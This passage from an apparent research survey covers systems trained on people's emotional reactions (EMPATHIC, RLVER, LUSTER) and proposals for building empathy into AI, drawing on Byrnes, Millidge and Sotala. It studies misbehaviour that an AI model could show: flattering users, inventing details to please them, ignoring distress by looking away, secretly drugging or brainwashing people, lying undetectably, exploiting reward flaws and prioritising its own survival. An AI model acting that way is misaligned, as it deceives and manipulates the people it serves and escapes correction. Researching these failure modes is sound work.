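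If human valence worked like this, adding up a person's feelings over time would measure her welfare poorly. While her needs stay the same, the sum of r(t) depends only on where she starts and finishes. The person who goes from 1 to 2 and the one who goes from 10 to 20 would both have a total of log 2, or about 0.69, although the second is ten times better off throughout. The assistant would have to measure each person's circumstances separately.

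Sennesh and Ramstead propose this model and support it with published findings about worms, but don't test it on human data. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for such sensors in vertebrates, and that a human version would need many more dimensions, learned associations, and an understanding of other minds. They chose *C. elegans* partly because it doesn't learn to associate events across time. Its movements depend on what it senses now, so a researcher can study what attracts it without first working out what it expects. Research on the worm therefore doesn't show how to interpret feelings that depend on expectations, as when the resident smiles at her calendar on Tuesday because of a visit on Thursday.

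## Systems trained on people's emotional reactions

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so researchers who want to train a system on people's feelings have to turn those feelings into numbers. They have tried fixed scores for smiles, guesses at which button a person would press, estimates of how much money a person watching has just won or lost, and the mood of an imaginary person played by a language model. A system can learn something from each of these numbers, but none directly measures how well anyone's life is going.

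### Smiles as points, faces as button presses

The simplest method gives each facial expression a fixed score. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment in which Broekens added scores for a person's expressions to the reward a robot received from its task. The robot learned faster than one without the extra reward. Broekens needed nine stickers on the person's face to recognise the expressions. The task's own reward already defined what the robot should learn, so the expressions only had to speed up learning.

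A later method called face valuing learned to predict future reward from features of the user's face. It adapted quickly when the user's preferences changed in a grip-selection task, but the results came from a single, well-trained user.

Other researchers started from TAMER, a method inspired by clicker training for animals. A person watches an agent and presses a button to approve or disapprove, and the agent learns to predict these presses. In DQN-TAMER, an existing emotion classifier read the trainer's face, and a fixed table converted each emotion into a press. Cui and colleagues point out that nobody adjusted this table to suit the task. If the trainer laughed at a friend's joke, the agent would have treated the laugh as approval of whatever it was doing.

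Li and colleagues instead used data to learn how facial expressions relate to approval and disapproval. People training an agent press buttons often at first and then largely stop, so it would be useful if their expressions could replace the missing presses. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a character in a Mario game with key presses while a camera filmed them. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would also train the character, but only the key presses did, because software couldn't yet read faces accurately enough in a busy museum. They later used data from 498 people to train a network to guess from a face whether the person was approving or disapproving. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these guesses alone.

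The guesses were more accurate for people who thought their faces mattered, because they exaggerated their expressions. But an expression exaggerated for a machine is closer to a message than to an unplanned reaction. The network's training target was also a button press, which is a stated judgement. Suppose the resident pressed "bad" whenever a visitor arrived, because she had decided she didn't want any, but her face still brightened. A network trained on those presses would learn to classify her brightened face as disapproval, and the data would no longer show the conflict between her stated judgement and her face.

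### EMPATHIC

Cui and colleagues wanted to use reactions from people who were not trying to teach anything. Their framework, EMPATHIC, is the one that treats reactions as clues to a person's hidden reward function, written Rᴴ. A second function, Ξ, gives the probability of each reaction, and the agent tries to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward that Rᴴ assigns at step t, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

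Nobody can write Ξ down, since it would have to specify how likely a given person is to frown at a given disappointment. EMPATHIC therefore works in two stages. In the first, researchers give people a reason to want an agent to succeed at a task with a known score, film them as they watch, and train a network to predict the score from their reactions. In the second, the network predicts an agent's unknown score from a viewer's reactions, and these predictions guide the agent. Because the network's only input is the person's reactions, researchers can try it on a different task.

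For the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, each watched a cartoon bus drive around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each watcher started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a bus in each of three rounds, and gained or lost chips according to its earnings. The researchers also let watchers choose among buses that differed only in appearance, hoping that this would make them care more about their bus.

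The researchers made the bus drive badly on purpose because they expected surprises to provoke stronger reactions. It switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, and sometimes changed target halfway. The researchers told the watchers only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Before giving these recordings to a network, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched the faces alongside a version of the game in which coloured patches hid the objects, then ranked the three types of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0.

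The six judges averaged 0.209, which means they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge scored 0.569, or 78% of pairs, and only that result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing six people. The worst scored −0.176. The faces contained information about the payoffs, but most judges could extract very little of it.

The recordings also cast doubt on treating smiles as approval. Smiles were among the most common gestures, but they were not strongly connected with good or bad events. Frowns were a better sign of losses, and nods were a better sign of gains. Both tended to begin about a second and a half after the event.

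### From gestures to a ranking

The network received measurements of facial movements and head motion from a short period after each event. It estimated a probability for each of the event's possible values, +6, −1 and −5. The system combined these estimates by using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the six possible rankings of the objects.

Suppose the bus hits one type of object and the watcher nods. From the nod, the network gives a probability of 0.60 to +6, 0.25 to −1 and 0.15 to −5. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, there is now a 60% chance that this type of object is the best. After a second, similar nod at the same type, the chance is

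0.60² / (0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.36 / 0.445 = 81%.

Repeated observations can thus make a weak signal useful, though the result depends on the starting assumptions. The system had the most trouble when the researchers started it with 90% confidence in a ranking that swapped the roadblock and the parked car. People's reactions to these two losses were very similar, so a single gesture was better evidence of whether an event was bad than of how bad it was.

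The learned network ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024) on rounds the researchers had held back from training. But these rounds came from the same 17 people as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the network would work on other people's reactions.

A live trial tested the agent with new people. Because of the pandemic, the authors recruited ten friends and ran the sessions informally at home, without paying them or letting them practise driving first. The agent updated its ranking from each friend's face and changed its driving to match. It earned more than an agent that moved at random in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking with the highest probability at the end was one that leads to the best possible driving, but the agent gave a good ranking a fairly high probability in only three. Random driving is an easy standard to beat, and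 the authors' friends are not a typical group of users.

The last test applied the network to a different task. Fourteen of the original watchers saw a robot arm sort objects, and they earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The network scored how positive a watcher's reaction looked at each moment, and the researchers averaged these scores over each of the arm's eight movements. Ranking the movements by average score gave a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by payoff (p = 0.034). This ranking pooled the reactions of everyone who had watched, as Cowen's webcam study did, but an assistant with one resident would have only that person's reactions.

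Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether each move was the best one available and how much the bus could expect to earn from then on. Those networks never did better than a program that always predicts the average. They suspect this happened because two consecutive moments can look nearly identical on film but have different labels. The version that worked relied on gains and losses that happened at a visible moment. Much of what matters to the resident, such as the slow progress of her family history, has no such moment.

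### What the payments stood for

Because of the payments, the researchers knew what each student wanted, which an assistant in a home doesn't know. A bored student with no stake in the bus might have enjoyed the crashes, but since money depended on every passenger, the researchers could assume that a pickup was good news and label the student's face accordingly. EMPATHIC therefore shows that a network can recover, better than chance, a payoff the researchers already knew. It doesn't show that faces reveal welfare, because the researchers measured nothing about how well the students were doing except their earnings.

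Training the resident's assistant this way would require a number for how much each visit is worth to her, which is what the assistant is supposed to find out. A designer could instead use a network trained on strangers who won and lost money, and hope that a person's face responds to friendship as it does to money. The sorting test supports only transfer from one paid task to another, which is a much smaller step. The live trial is slightly more encouraging because the friends had no money at stake, but they still knew they were watching an agent that was supposed to do well at a game.

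Cui and colleagues acknowledge that changing expectations could strongly affect reactions, and their network doesn't model those expectations. The people watching also had nothing to do except look at the screen.

Brain recordings wouldn't remove the need for labels either. Cui and colleagues mention earlier work that used brain signals as implicit feedback, which a polite smile wouldn't hide. Researchers often look for the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity shortly after a person notices a mistake. An agent could use this signal to detect that it has done something the person thinks is wrong. But people also notice trivial mistakes, and they can fail to notice serious ones. If the assistant picked up such a signal as a guest walked in, the resident might not want him there, or she might only have expected somebody else.

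### Predicting a feeling before causing it

A system that relies on people's reactions learns that an action was upsetting only after taking it. To choose good actions, it has to predict how people would feel about a situation.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2022), in *How Would the Viewer Feel?*, collected over 60,000 videos to train models to predict viewers' emotional responses. One dataset labels each video with the range of emotions it evoked in viewers. For the other, people judged which of two videos was more pleasant, and a model learned a continuous scale from those comparisons, much as a reward model learns scores from choices between answers. Networks originally trained to recognise actions could learn both tasks, though not perfectly.

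If the assistant could imagine two versions of Thursday, one with the friend at the table and one with the resident alone at her desk, it could score each for pleasantness before inviting anyone. But the labels come from viewers, who may feel very differently from the people on the screen. A clip of a man slipping on ice can make viewers laugh even if he hurt his wrist, and a model that correctly predicted their laughter would not be predicting how he felt. The scores also reflect what viewers in general find pleasant, whereas the assistant has to serve one person, who says she doesn't want visitors.

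According to Cui and colleagues, Zadok and others modelled the probability that people demonstrating a task would smile at each point, and improved a learning agent's exploration by steering it towards situations with a higher predicted probability. The smile served as a hint about where to explore, so it could mislead the agent fairly often without ruining the result.

### A language model that plays the user

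Conversation systems have taken prediction further by simulating the whole person. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, train a language model on the changing mood of a user who doesn't exist. They work at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, and the results below are the company's own. Each training conversation goes through these steps:

1. A language model writes a character with a personality, a background story and a hidden intention, such as wanting the other person to listen. The story specifies which kinds of reply will raise the character's mood and which will lower it.
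2. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, plays the character and begins the conversation.
3. The model in training replies.
4. The simulator works out how the reply would make the character feel, changes an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message.
5. The exchange continues until it reaches a set length, or until the score falls to zero.
6. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts the model to earn more of it.

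The reward is 0.80 whether the character's mood goes from 40 to 20 to 80 or stays at 80 throughout. It therefore ignores how long the character was miserable, as people do when they judge a past episode by its peak and its end.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters, on 500 scenarios and tested it on 100 others from the same framework. Training raised its average final score from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and the share that ended at the top of the scale rose from 2% to 42%. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test.

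The best version had to write out private reasoning about the user before each reply. Without this step, the same algorithm reached only 61.7. The model's other abilities changed little, with its score falling from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and rising from 26.7 to 28.0 on a coding test. Its score on everyday chat rose from 37.8 to 62.1, a smaller gain than on emotional support, and 30% of the everyday chats still ended badly.

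Training also shifted the model from offering solutions to offering empathy. On a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), it moved from −4.5 to about +4.1. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare.

### What a simulated user can and can't establish

A simulator lets researchers run thousands of conversations without upsetting anyone, and repeat them with one feature changed. Because the researchers decide what each character secretly wants, they can also check whether the model satisfies it. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a small model can learn, over several turns, to satisfy an intention that nobody has told it. Their records of reply length also suggest that the model didn't raise its score simply by writing longer replies.

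They don't show that real people would feel better. DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so a model that had learned its peculiarities would have done well on the test. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established psychological measure. This supports using the score to compare models, but the correlation can disappear once a model has been trained to raise the score.

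The results depended heavily on how the simulated user behaved. Wang and colleagues built a second version that was harder to please and was instructed never to reveal its hidden intention. It responded positively to 33% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52% for the original. When it replaced the original user in the test, the best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Models trained with the second version scored lower on both tests, with 66.4 on the original and 44.7 on the harder one, probably because they received too little positive feedback during training. Someone as guarded as the resident might therefore be hard for a model trained with the original user to support, and might also give too little positive feedback to train a model well.

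Another group, Zhang and colleagues, used the method as a comparison for their own system, EmoLLM. It raised the score for empathic appropriateness on conversations about emotional events only from 3.84 to 4.10. This doesn't contradict the larger gain from 13.3 to 79.2, because their starting model was newer and already fairly good, and their users were simulated too. But it suggests that the larger gain depended a lot on the particular test and on how badly the original model did on it.

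Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change of mood through reasoning steps that a researcher can read. In mathematics, a verifiable reward usually means that a program can compare an answer with the correct one. An imaginary person has no correct mood to compare against, so a researcher can check only whether the reasoning fits the character.

The reward may not measure a feeling. The character's mood is designed to rise when a reply suits his hidden intention and fall when it doesn't, so the reward is closer to a measure of whether an unstated preference was satisfied. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes that he did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. Even if he was at fault, the reward would favour telling him that he wasn't. The method doesn't always favour flattery, because another 66 characters want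 a critical analysis of what went wrong and 66 want help to reflect on themselves. But in each case the model is rewarded for giving the character what he wants, and a real person may need something else.

EmoLLM, the system that infers a user's appraisals before replying, tries to look further ahead. It can predict several steps of how a reply will change the user's needs and emotions, and part of its reward depends on the predicted emotional course of the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues prove that stopping after n steps misjudges the long-run value of a reply by at most

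γⁿ / (1 − γ) × R_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward at one step. With γ = 0.9 and two steps, the limit is 8.1 times R_max, and with ten steps it is still about 3.5 times, so neither guarantees much. In practice they look only a short way ahead, because errors in the predictions build up with each step. A reply that comforts the resident tonight and makes her more isolated by spring would be far beyond that range.

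### Rewarding an improvement in mood

A reward based on someone's current mood gives a system credit for meeting cheerful people. Rewarding the change in mood avoids this. Li and colleagues describe a robot that played chess with children and chose between several ways of showing empathy. Its reward was the change in how positive a child seemed after each attempt, and it came to favour whatever worked for that child. A preliminary study with 40 children found a positive effect. By contrast, a tutoring robot that spent two months in preschool classrooms with 34 children used a reward based on how positive and how engaged a child currently seemed, combined with fixed weights.

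Before-and-after comparisons can overstate a robot's effect, because people often cheer up without help. Suppose a child's mood is at −3 just after she loses her queen, and would recover to −1 in a minute by itself. If the robot encourages her and she reaches 0, its reward is 3, although it contributed only 1. A robot could get a lot of undeserved reward just by acting at a child's worst moments.

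Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, compare alternative replies at the same moment instead. Their system, LUSTER, helps people with tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. During training it writes several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each one with an emotion worth +1, 0 or −1. The reward for a reply is

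(its value − the average value) / the standard deviation of the values.

If four replies produce +1, 0, 0 and −1, their rewards are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the hotel is full, and three replies leave the user dissatisfied while the fourth leaves her neutral, the fourth gets a reward of about +1.73, more than the reply that pleased the user in the first example. The system is therefore rewarded for making a bad situation less bad, and it isn't penalized for a user's gloomy temperament.

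But this calculation discards the zero point of valence, so it can rate one reply best even when every reply upsets the person. The method also needs several reactions from someone in exactly the same state. A simulator can provide them by restarting from the same point, but the resident's mood will have changed by the time she hears a second answer to her question.

Feng and colleagues also tested emotion as the only reward in this final stage of training. Using two small language models, they compared it with a reward for completing the task and with a weighted sum of the two. Sentiment here is the simulated user's average emotion, on a scale from −1 to +1.

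| Reward in the final training | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no emotion modelling) | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With Llama, the emotion reward produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to please the user even when its replies contained missing or invented details. With Phi, the same reward slightly increased the number of completed tasks, so pleasing users doesn't always conflict with completing tasks. Training with both rewards led to the most completed tasks for either model, but with a smaller gain in sentiment.

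Unlike Wang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues also tested their system, LUSTER, on real people. Paid workers carried out assigned tasks and then rated how they felt on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.22 for LUSTER, 4.05 for a version without emotion modelling or the final training, and 3.86 for an older system. Feng and colleagues report statistical significance only for comparisons with the older system, so the difference of 0.17 between the first two may be due to chance. The workers also wrote much shorter requests than the simulated user did, even when booking a hotel, where people mostly want the same thing.

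### Feelings as a limit

A system can use people's feelings to restrict its actions as well as to calculate its reward. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose this for apps that support people with depression or addiction. Their reward combines the user's engagement with how well an action suits her emotional state, and subtracts a penalty for unsafe actions. A separate cost function counts emotional and ethical violations, and the system must keep the expected total below a threshold.

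The threshold matters because a weighted sum lets gains on one measure offset harm on another. If a late-night notification gains 5 points for engagement and loses 3 for distress, the sum favours sending it. A limit on distress can rule it out however much engagement it would bring. During training, the method increases the penalty for violations whenever the total exceeds the limit, d, and reduces it when the total falls below d.

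Keerthana and Gupta offer this as a framework for later experiments. Much would depend on the emotion detector, since distress that the software misses wouldn't be counted. Maximising engagement is also a doubtful goal for people with addictions, who may feel a strong urge to use an app they don't enjoy. Because the limit applies to an average, a system could stay within it while badly upsetting a few people, as long as it treated everyone else gently.

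## Making another's feelings matter to the system itself

An assistant that learns to infer people's feelings from their faces, voices and words could still be indifferent to those feelings, and it could use what it learns for any goal, including a bad one. A swindler who phones the resident every week may read her loneliness better than her own daughter does. He hears her voice lift when he asks about her day, and he uses that to sell her something.

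Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something similar oneself, and from empathic concern, which is wanting the other person to be well. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), Albarracin, Pae and colleagues cite evidence that these parts can occur separately in the brain and in behaviour. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge gives the extreme example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly to maximise its reward. AIXI would model a person's mind very well, but that person's distress would not matter to it.

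Since 2025, prominent researchers including Geoffrey Hinton have called for AI with something like maternal instincts. A programmer would still have to decide what to write in the reward function. Systems that learn from smiles or mood scores already have rewards that depend on people's feelings, but only through a sensor or a simulator, so a false smile can produce as much reward as a real one. The reward could instead depend on what the system itself believes someone feels. The assistant would then get no reward from a smile it knew the resident was forcing.

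### How a brain might do it

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who compared Barrett's and Ekman's views of emotion, has studied for years how the human brain makes other people's feelings matter to us. He wants to apply the answer to "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human abilities and learn much as he thinks the brain does. Programmers would write its reward function, whereas ours evolved.

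The difficulty is that a brain learns its concepts from scratch. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "my sister is in pain", yet that thought has to trigger an inborn reaction. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes that this happens in five steps:

1. The brain learns a model of the world that includes other people and their feelings. So far, a thought about someone's pain is just a pattern of activity, with no effect on reward.
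2. Inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and eye contact switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
3. Meanwhile, another part of the brain learns from its owner's pains and pleasures which patterns of activity go with them.
4. When the "person" signal comes on, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. Any feeling it represents in that fraction of a second therefore belongs to the other person. The part that learned from its owner's feelings responds to this one too, in a form that inborn circuits can use.
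5. Those circuits produce a reward or a punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and how important the encounter seems.

In simplified form, the last step is

reward = f × a × v,

where v is the valence of the feeling attributed to the other person, a is the importance of the encounter, and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose the assistant believes that the resident's sore wrist has a valence of −4. With f = 1 and a = 0.5, it receives a reward of −2, which gives it a reason to help. With f = −1 it would receive +2 and have a reason to hurt her. Byrnes would probably fix f above zero in an AI, though he worries that a system without spite might be worse at simulating people who feel it.

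Another person's feelings can matter to you even when that person is absent. *Social drives 1* (2025) explains this with a spider. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for one that you know is behind you. If only the sight of a spider caused punishment, your brain would soon learn to close your eyes. Byrnes argues that the brain generalises before it computes the reward, so the thought of a nearby spider is enough like the sight of one to set off the same punishment, even with your eyes closed. In the same way, a friend's pain can trouble you when she is in another city. If the assistant's reward depended only on the camera, the resident's pain would stop affecting that reward as soon as she left the room.

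All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes says his confidence falls as the argument proceeds, and he describes the final circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the brain the "person" signal is. Rats will free a trapped rat they are friendly towards, which fits the account, but he notes that a simpler mechanism, such as an inborn liking for another rat's happy squeaks, could explain this too.

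An engineer could try the idea without copying any neurons. Byrnes leans towards letting a system learn about people from large amounts of video, then using interpretability methods to find its concepts of human emotions and connect the reward to them. But as with probes for a user's mood, the result would depend heavily on whether outside observers or the people themselves labelled the emotions.

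### Wanting her well and wanting her approval

When f is positive, the circuit produces what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. The system receives a reward for believing that a friend feels good and a punishment for believing that she feels bad. The same mechanism produces Approval Reward when the friend's feeling is about the system. Sympathy Reward would make the assistant want the resident to enjoy her afternoon, and Approval Reward would also make it want her to think well of the assistant.

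Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain both sympathy and the wish for approval. Eye contact, a face turning towards you and someone saying "hey" all switch on the "person" signal strongly, and they usually happen when the other person is thinking about you. Much of the brain's practice is therefore on other people's feelings about you. This could also explain why some people care more about others' suffering and others care more about being admired. A person who barely reacts to a stranger across the street but reacts strongly to eye contact would mostly learn to want admiration. By the same reasoning, video alone might teach an AI sympathy but not a desire for approval, because the people on the screen aren't thinking about it.

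Sympathy Reward punishes the assistant when it believes that the resident is in pain. The assistant can reduce the punishment by helping her, but also by ceasing to believe that she is in pain. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people do the latter. They turn their attention elsewhere, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, come to see her as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that she is fine. An assistant might point its camera away from her or misclassify her groans as plumbing noise.

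Byrnes is more puzzled that anyone keeps looking. He suggests that anxiety holds people's attention against their will, and that Approval Reward makes them enjoy picturing themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it. He would probably also reward an AI just for paying attention to people. That might keep the camera on the resident, but the assistant could still interpret what it saw in whatever way was most comfortable.

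Sympathy can also mislead a system that is paying attention to others' feelings. The assistant might relieve the resident's distress tonight but leave her worse off next month, or help her in a way that is bad for the nurse. A separate problem is deciding which beings should trigger sympathy, since people can feel it for teddy bears and withhold it from slaves.

### Bliss and the restraint on it

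*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what these rewards would do in a machine far more powerful than any person. Sympathy Reward makes the machine care about people feeling more pleasure and less displeasure, and Byrnes expects it to pursue that outcome by whatever means work best. It might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Critics of Hibbard's plan for machines that value human happiness have raised a similar worry.

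Approval Reward could restrain such a machine. Suppose the assistant works out that a sedative in the resident's tea would make her calmer. Sympathy Reward would encourage this, but Approval Reward would discourage it because she would be appalled if she knew. Byrnes argues that in people, Approval Reward develops into pride, respect for others' preferences and a wish to be honest, and that it usually outweighs Sympathy Reward. Few people want to secretly drug an unhappy friend, even if they are sure it would cheer her up.

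Byrnes has serious doubts about relying on this, and he presents them as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well partly because they might get caught. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures being found out and feeling ashamed. But a vastly more intelligent machine could think of lies that nobody would discover. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

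The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't catch them. A man may try to live up to a cartoon character, and he has no reason to brainwash the character because it doesn't exist. Byrnes also notices that he worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he is right, which suggests that he takes pride in honesty itself. The pessimist answers that people with unchecked power often go wrong, so pride may need occasional contact with others who can object. Byrnes concludes that such a motive could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets it up correctly.

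The pessimist also fears that the desire for bliss will slowly overcome the machine's other motives, because a machine that respects social norms might gradually change them until people accept the drips. The optimist replies that a machine with foresight would notice where this was leading, and its better motives would lead it to resist. The optimist adds that Sympathy Reward overrides everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should be useful without taking over, though nobody knows what that strength is.

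The safe range might also shrink as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose it multiplies each plan's gain in pleasure by 0.1 and subtracts 5 for disapproval. A sedative that adds 20 units of pleasure scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the machine rejects it. If it later finds a plan that adds 1,000 units, that plan scores 100 − 5 = 95, so the machine accepts it. Disapproval would keep restraining the machine only if it grew with the gain or ruled some acts out altogether. Byrnes hopes for something closer to ruling acts out, but he has no reward function that guarantees it.

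An AI that learns to seek a particular person's approval can learn the wrong lesson, because every success involves pleasing that person but only some involve being honest. Byrnes thinks it is easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. He would rather start with a system that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things, and hope that it comes to take pride in sharing the truth. He calls this his favourite plan but says he expects it to fail.

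A system's reactions also have to keep their meaning as it learns. If designers keep training them on new examples, the system will eventually meet situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this learning as a constant push towards exploiting flaws in the reward. If designers stop training them, the system's understanding keeps changing and the reactions lose their original meaning. For example, an assistant that learned to treat the resident's stillness as calm would still approve of it after a new medicine made her listless. Byrnes leans towards continued training because human life works that way, but he is uncomfortable with both choices.

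### Whether empathy comes free

Millidge thinks a basic form of empathy may need no special circuit. A brain can't experience every situation, so it learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Storing separate concepts of pain for oneself and for others would be wasteful, so "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" probably have similar representations. The reward model may therefore predict low reward for both, even in an agent whose reward is entirely selfish.

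A toy model with invented numbers shows how another's pain can matter to an agent. Suppose the agent predicts its reward by adding two weights, one that applies when someone is in pain and one that applies when the pain is in its own body. It has only ever experienced its own pain, which lowers its reward by 10, and training has split that reduction equally, so each weight is −5. When it sees someone else in pain, only the first weight applies, so it predicts −5 and dislikes that person's pain, although nothing has happened to its own body.

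In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that this empathy can't last. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time, but one bite is enough to teach the child the difference. The agent in the toy model will likewise learn that other people's pain doesn't lower its own reward. Further training moves the two weights towards 0 and −10, which predict both cases correctly and remove the empathy. Byrnes accepts that a baby might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged for the reason Millidge gives. He also accepts that the concepts go on overlapping, and thinks the brain's evolved mechanisms may use the overlap, but he denies that overlap alone keeps anyone caring.

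Millidge's evidence comes largely from animals. Rats will refuse to pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat, and elephants and dolphins look after unrelated companions that are injured. People also empathise more with species more closely related to them, as one would expect if similarity drives the effect. In a brain-imaging study, Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents first responded with empathy to both groups, then suppressed it for the other group. But a dedicated circuit like the one Byrnes proposes could also produce all of these results, so they don't settle the dispute.

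Commenters on Byrnes's essay suggested other ways empathy could survive. One argued that predicting people requires simulating them, and that simulating pain is unpleasant, but another pointed out that players can vividly imagine an opponent's dismay and enjoy it. A third suggested that a young animal's welfare depends on its companions' welfare, so its reward model would be right to value both. Byrnes answered that this stops being true when the animal grows up, and that people readily drop other childhood habits when their circumstances change.

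Byrnes's objection assumes that learning constantly corrects the system, as it does in a brain. If a developer trains a model and then fixes its weights, any empathy it still has will stay. Millidge suggests measuring that empathy by showing the system people in various states and observing how its reward model responds. He also admits that larger models may draw finer distinctions, making it easier for them to separate another's pain from their own.

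### Caring that people get what they want

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Kaj Sotala, who has also proposed that feelings encode the brain's value function, suggests that people constantly simulate each other, even to decide who should take which end of a table. In his account, caring about someone means simulating them and also valuing their getting what they would want. For example, he has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but when he imagines a friend who collected them finding a new one, he imagines her pleasure and is pleased himself.

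Sotala's idea differs from Sympathy Reward when a person wants something that won't make her feel better. A purely sympathetic assistant would have a reason to interrupt the resident's tedious work on her family history, while one built on Sotala's idea would be rewarded when she finished a chapter. It would also have no reason to put people on heroin drips, since hardly anyone wants that. But like any system that relies on preferences, it would give too little to someone who had adapted to hardship by wanting little.

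Sotala argues that AI systems have to simulate people to follow instructions well, so ordinary progress may supply most of what caring requires. *niceness is unnatural* argues instead that human kindness depends on quirks of the human mind and may fail in unexpected ways in a different mind. People may find it easy to feel each other's pain because they use the same machinery to model themselves and others. Sotala agrees that this helps, but he points out that some autistic people come to understand others very well through explicit reasoning, and that language models simulate people decently with a very different architecture.

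He also acknowledges that people sometimes override a child's wishes because they expect the child to be grateful later, and that cultures disagree about when this is right. Another difficulty he raises is that an AI might attach itself to the preferences of one person or group and impose them on everyone else. The least certain part of his proposal is the extra piece that turns simulation into care. He thinks it is small, but he doesn't say how to build it.

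### Agents that share each other's needs

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man (2024) built simple simulated agents that each had to keep an internal state near a healthy level, as an animal does with its energy or temperature. In some conditions an agent could observe its partner's state, and in others the partner's state directly affected the agent's own.

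A simplified formula shows why the coupling matters. Let x be the agent's energy, y its partner's, x* the healthy level and w the strength of the coupling:

reward = −(x − x*)² − w(y − x*)².

Suppose the healthy level is 10, the agent is at 10 and its partner is at 4. Without coupling, giving away a unit of food lowers the agent's reward from 0 to −1, so it keeps the food even when it can clearly see that its partner is starving. With coupling at w = 0.5, giving away one unit raises the reward from −18 to −13.5, and giving away two raises it to −12, the maximum. Larger gifts lower the reward again because the agent's own hunger reduces it more than the partner's relief increases it.

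Yoshida and Man tested their agents in three simple environments. Helping emerged only with coupling, and observing the partner's state was not enough. This fits Byrnes's view better than Millidge's, though such small agents may never have learned a concept of hunger that applied to both self and other. Because the coupling used the partner's true state, an agent had no expressions to misread and couldn't escape its partner's distress by looking away, as the assistant could.

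Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest that care could develop without anyone wiring agents together. They imagine agents that can be damaged and die, and that try to keep as many future options open as possible. Agents that depend on each other would gain by protecting each other's ability to act, and an agent might come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself. The argument is theoretical, though the paper outlines experiments, and it seems strongest for partners of similar power. The resident can do little to keep a machine running, and a machine with a strong drive to survive might put its own needs ahead of hers.

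### A dial for concern

Albarracin and colleagues separated prediction from concern more precisely, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy, written G. Here G is mostly the negative of the expected payoff. Each agent minimises

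G = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the partner's outcome counts. An agent that is learning about its partner also gets a bonus for actions that would reveal how much the partner cares.

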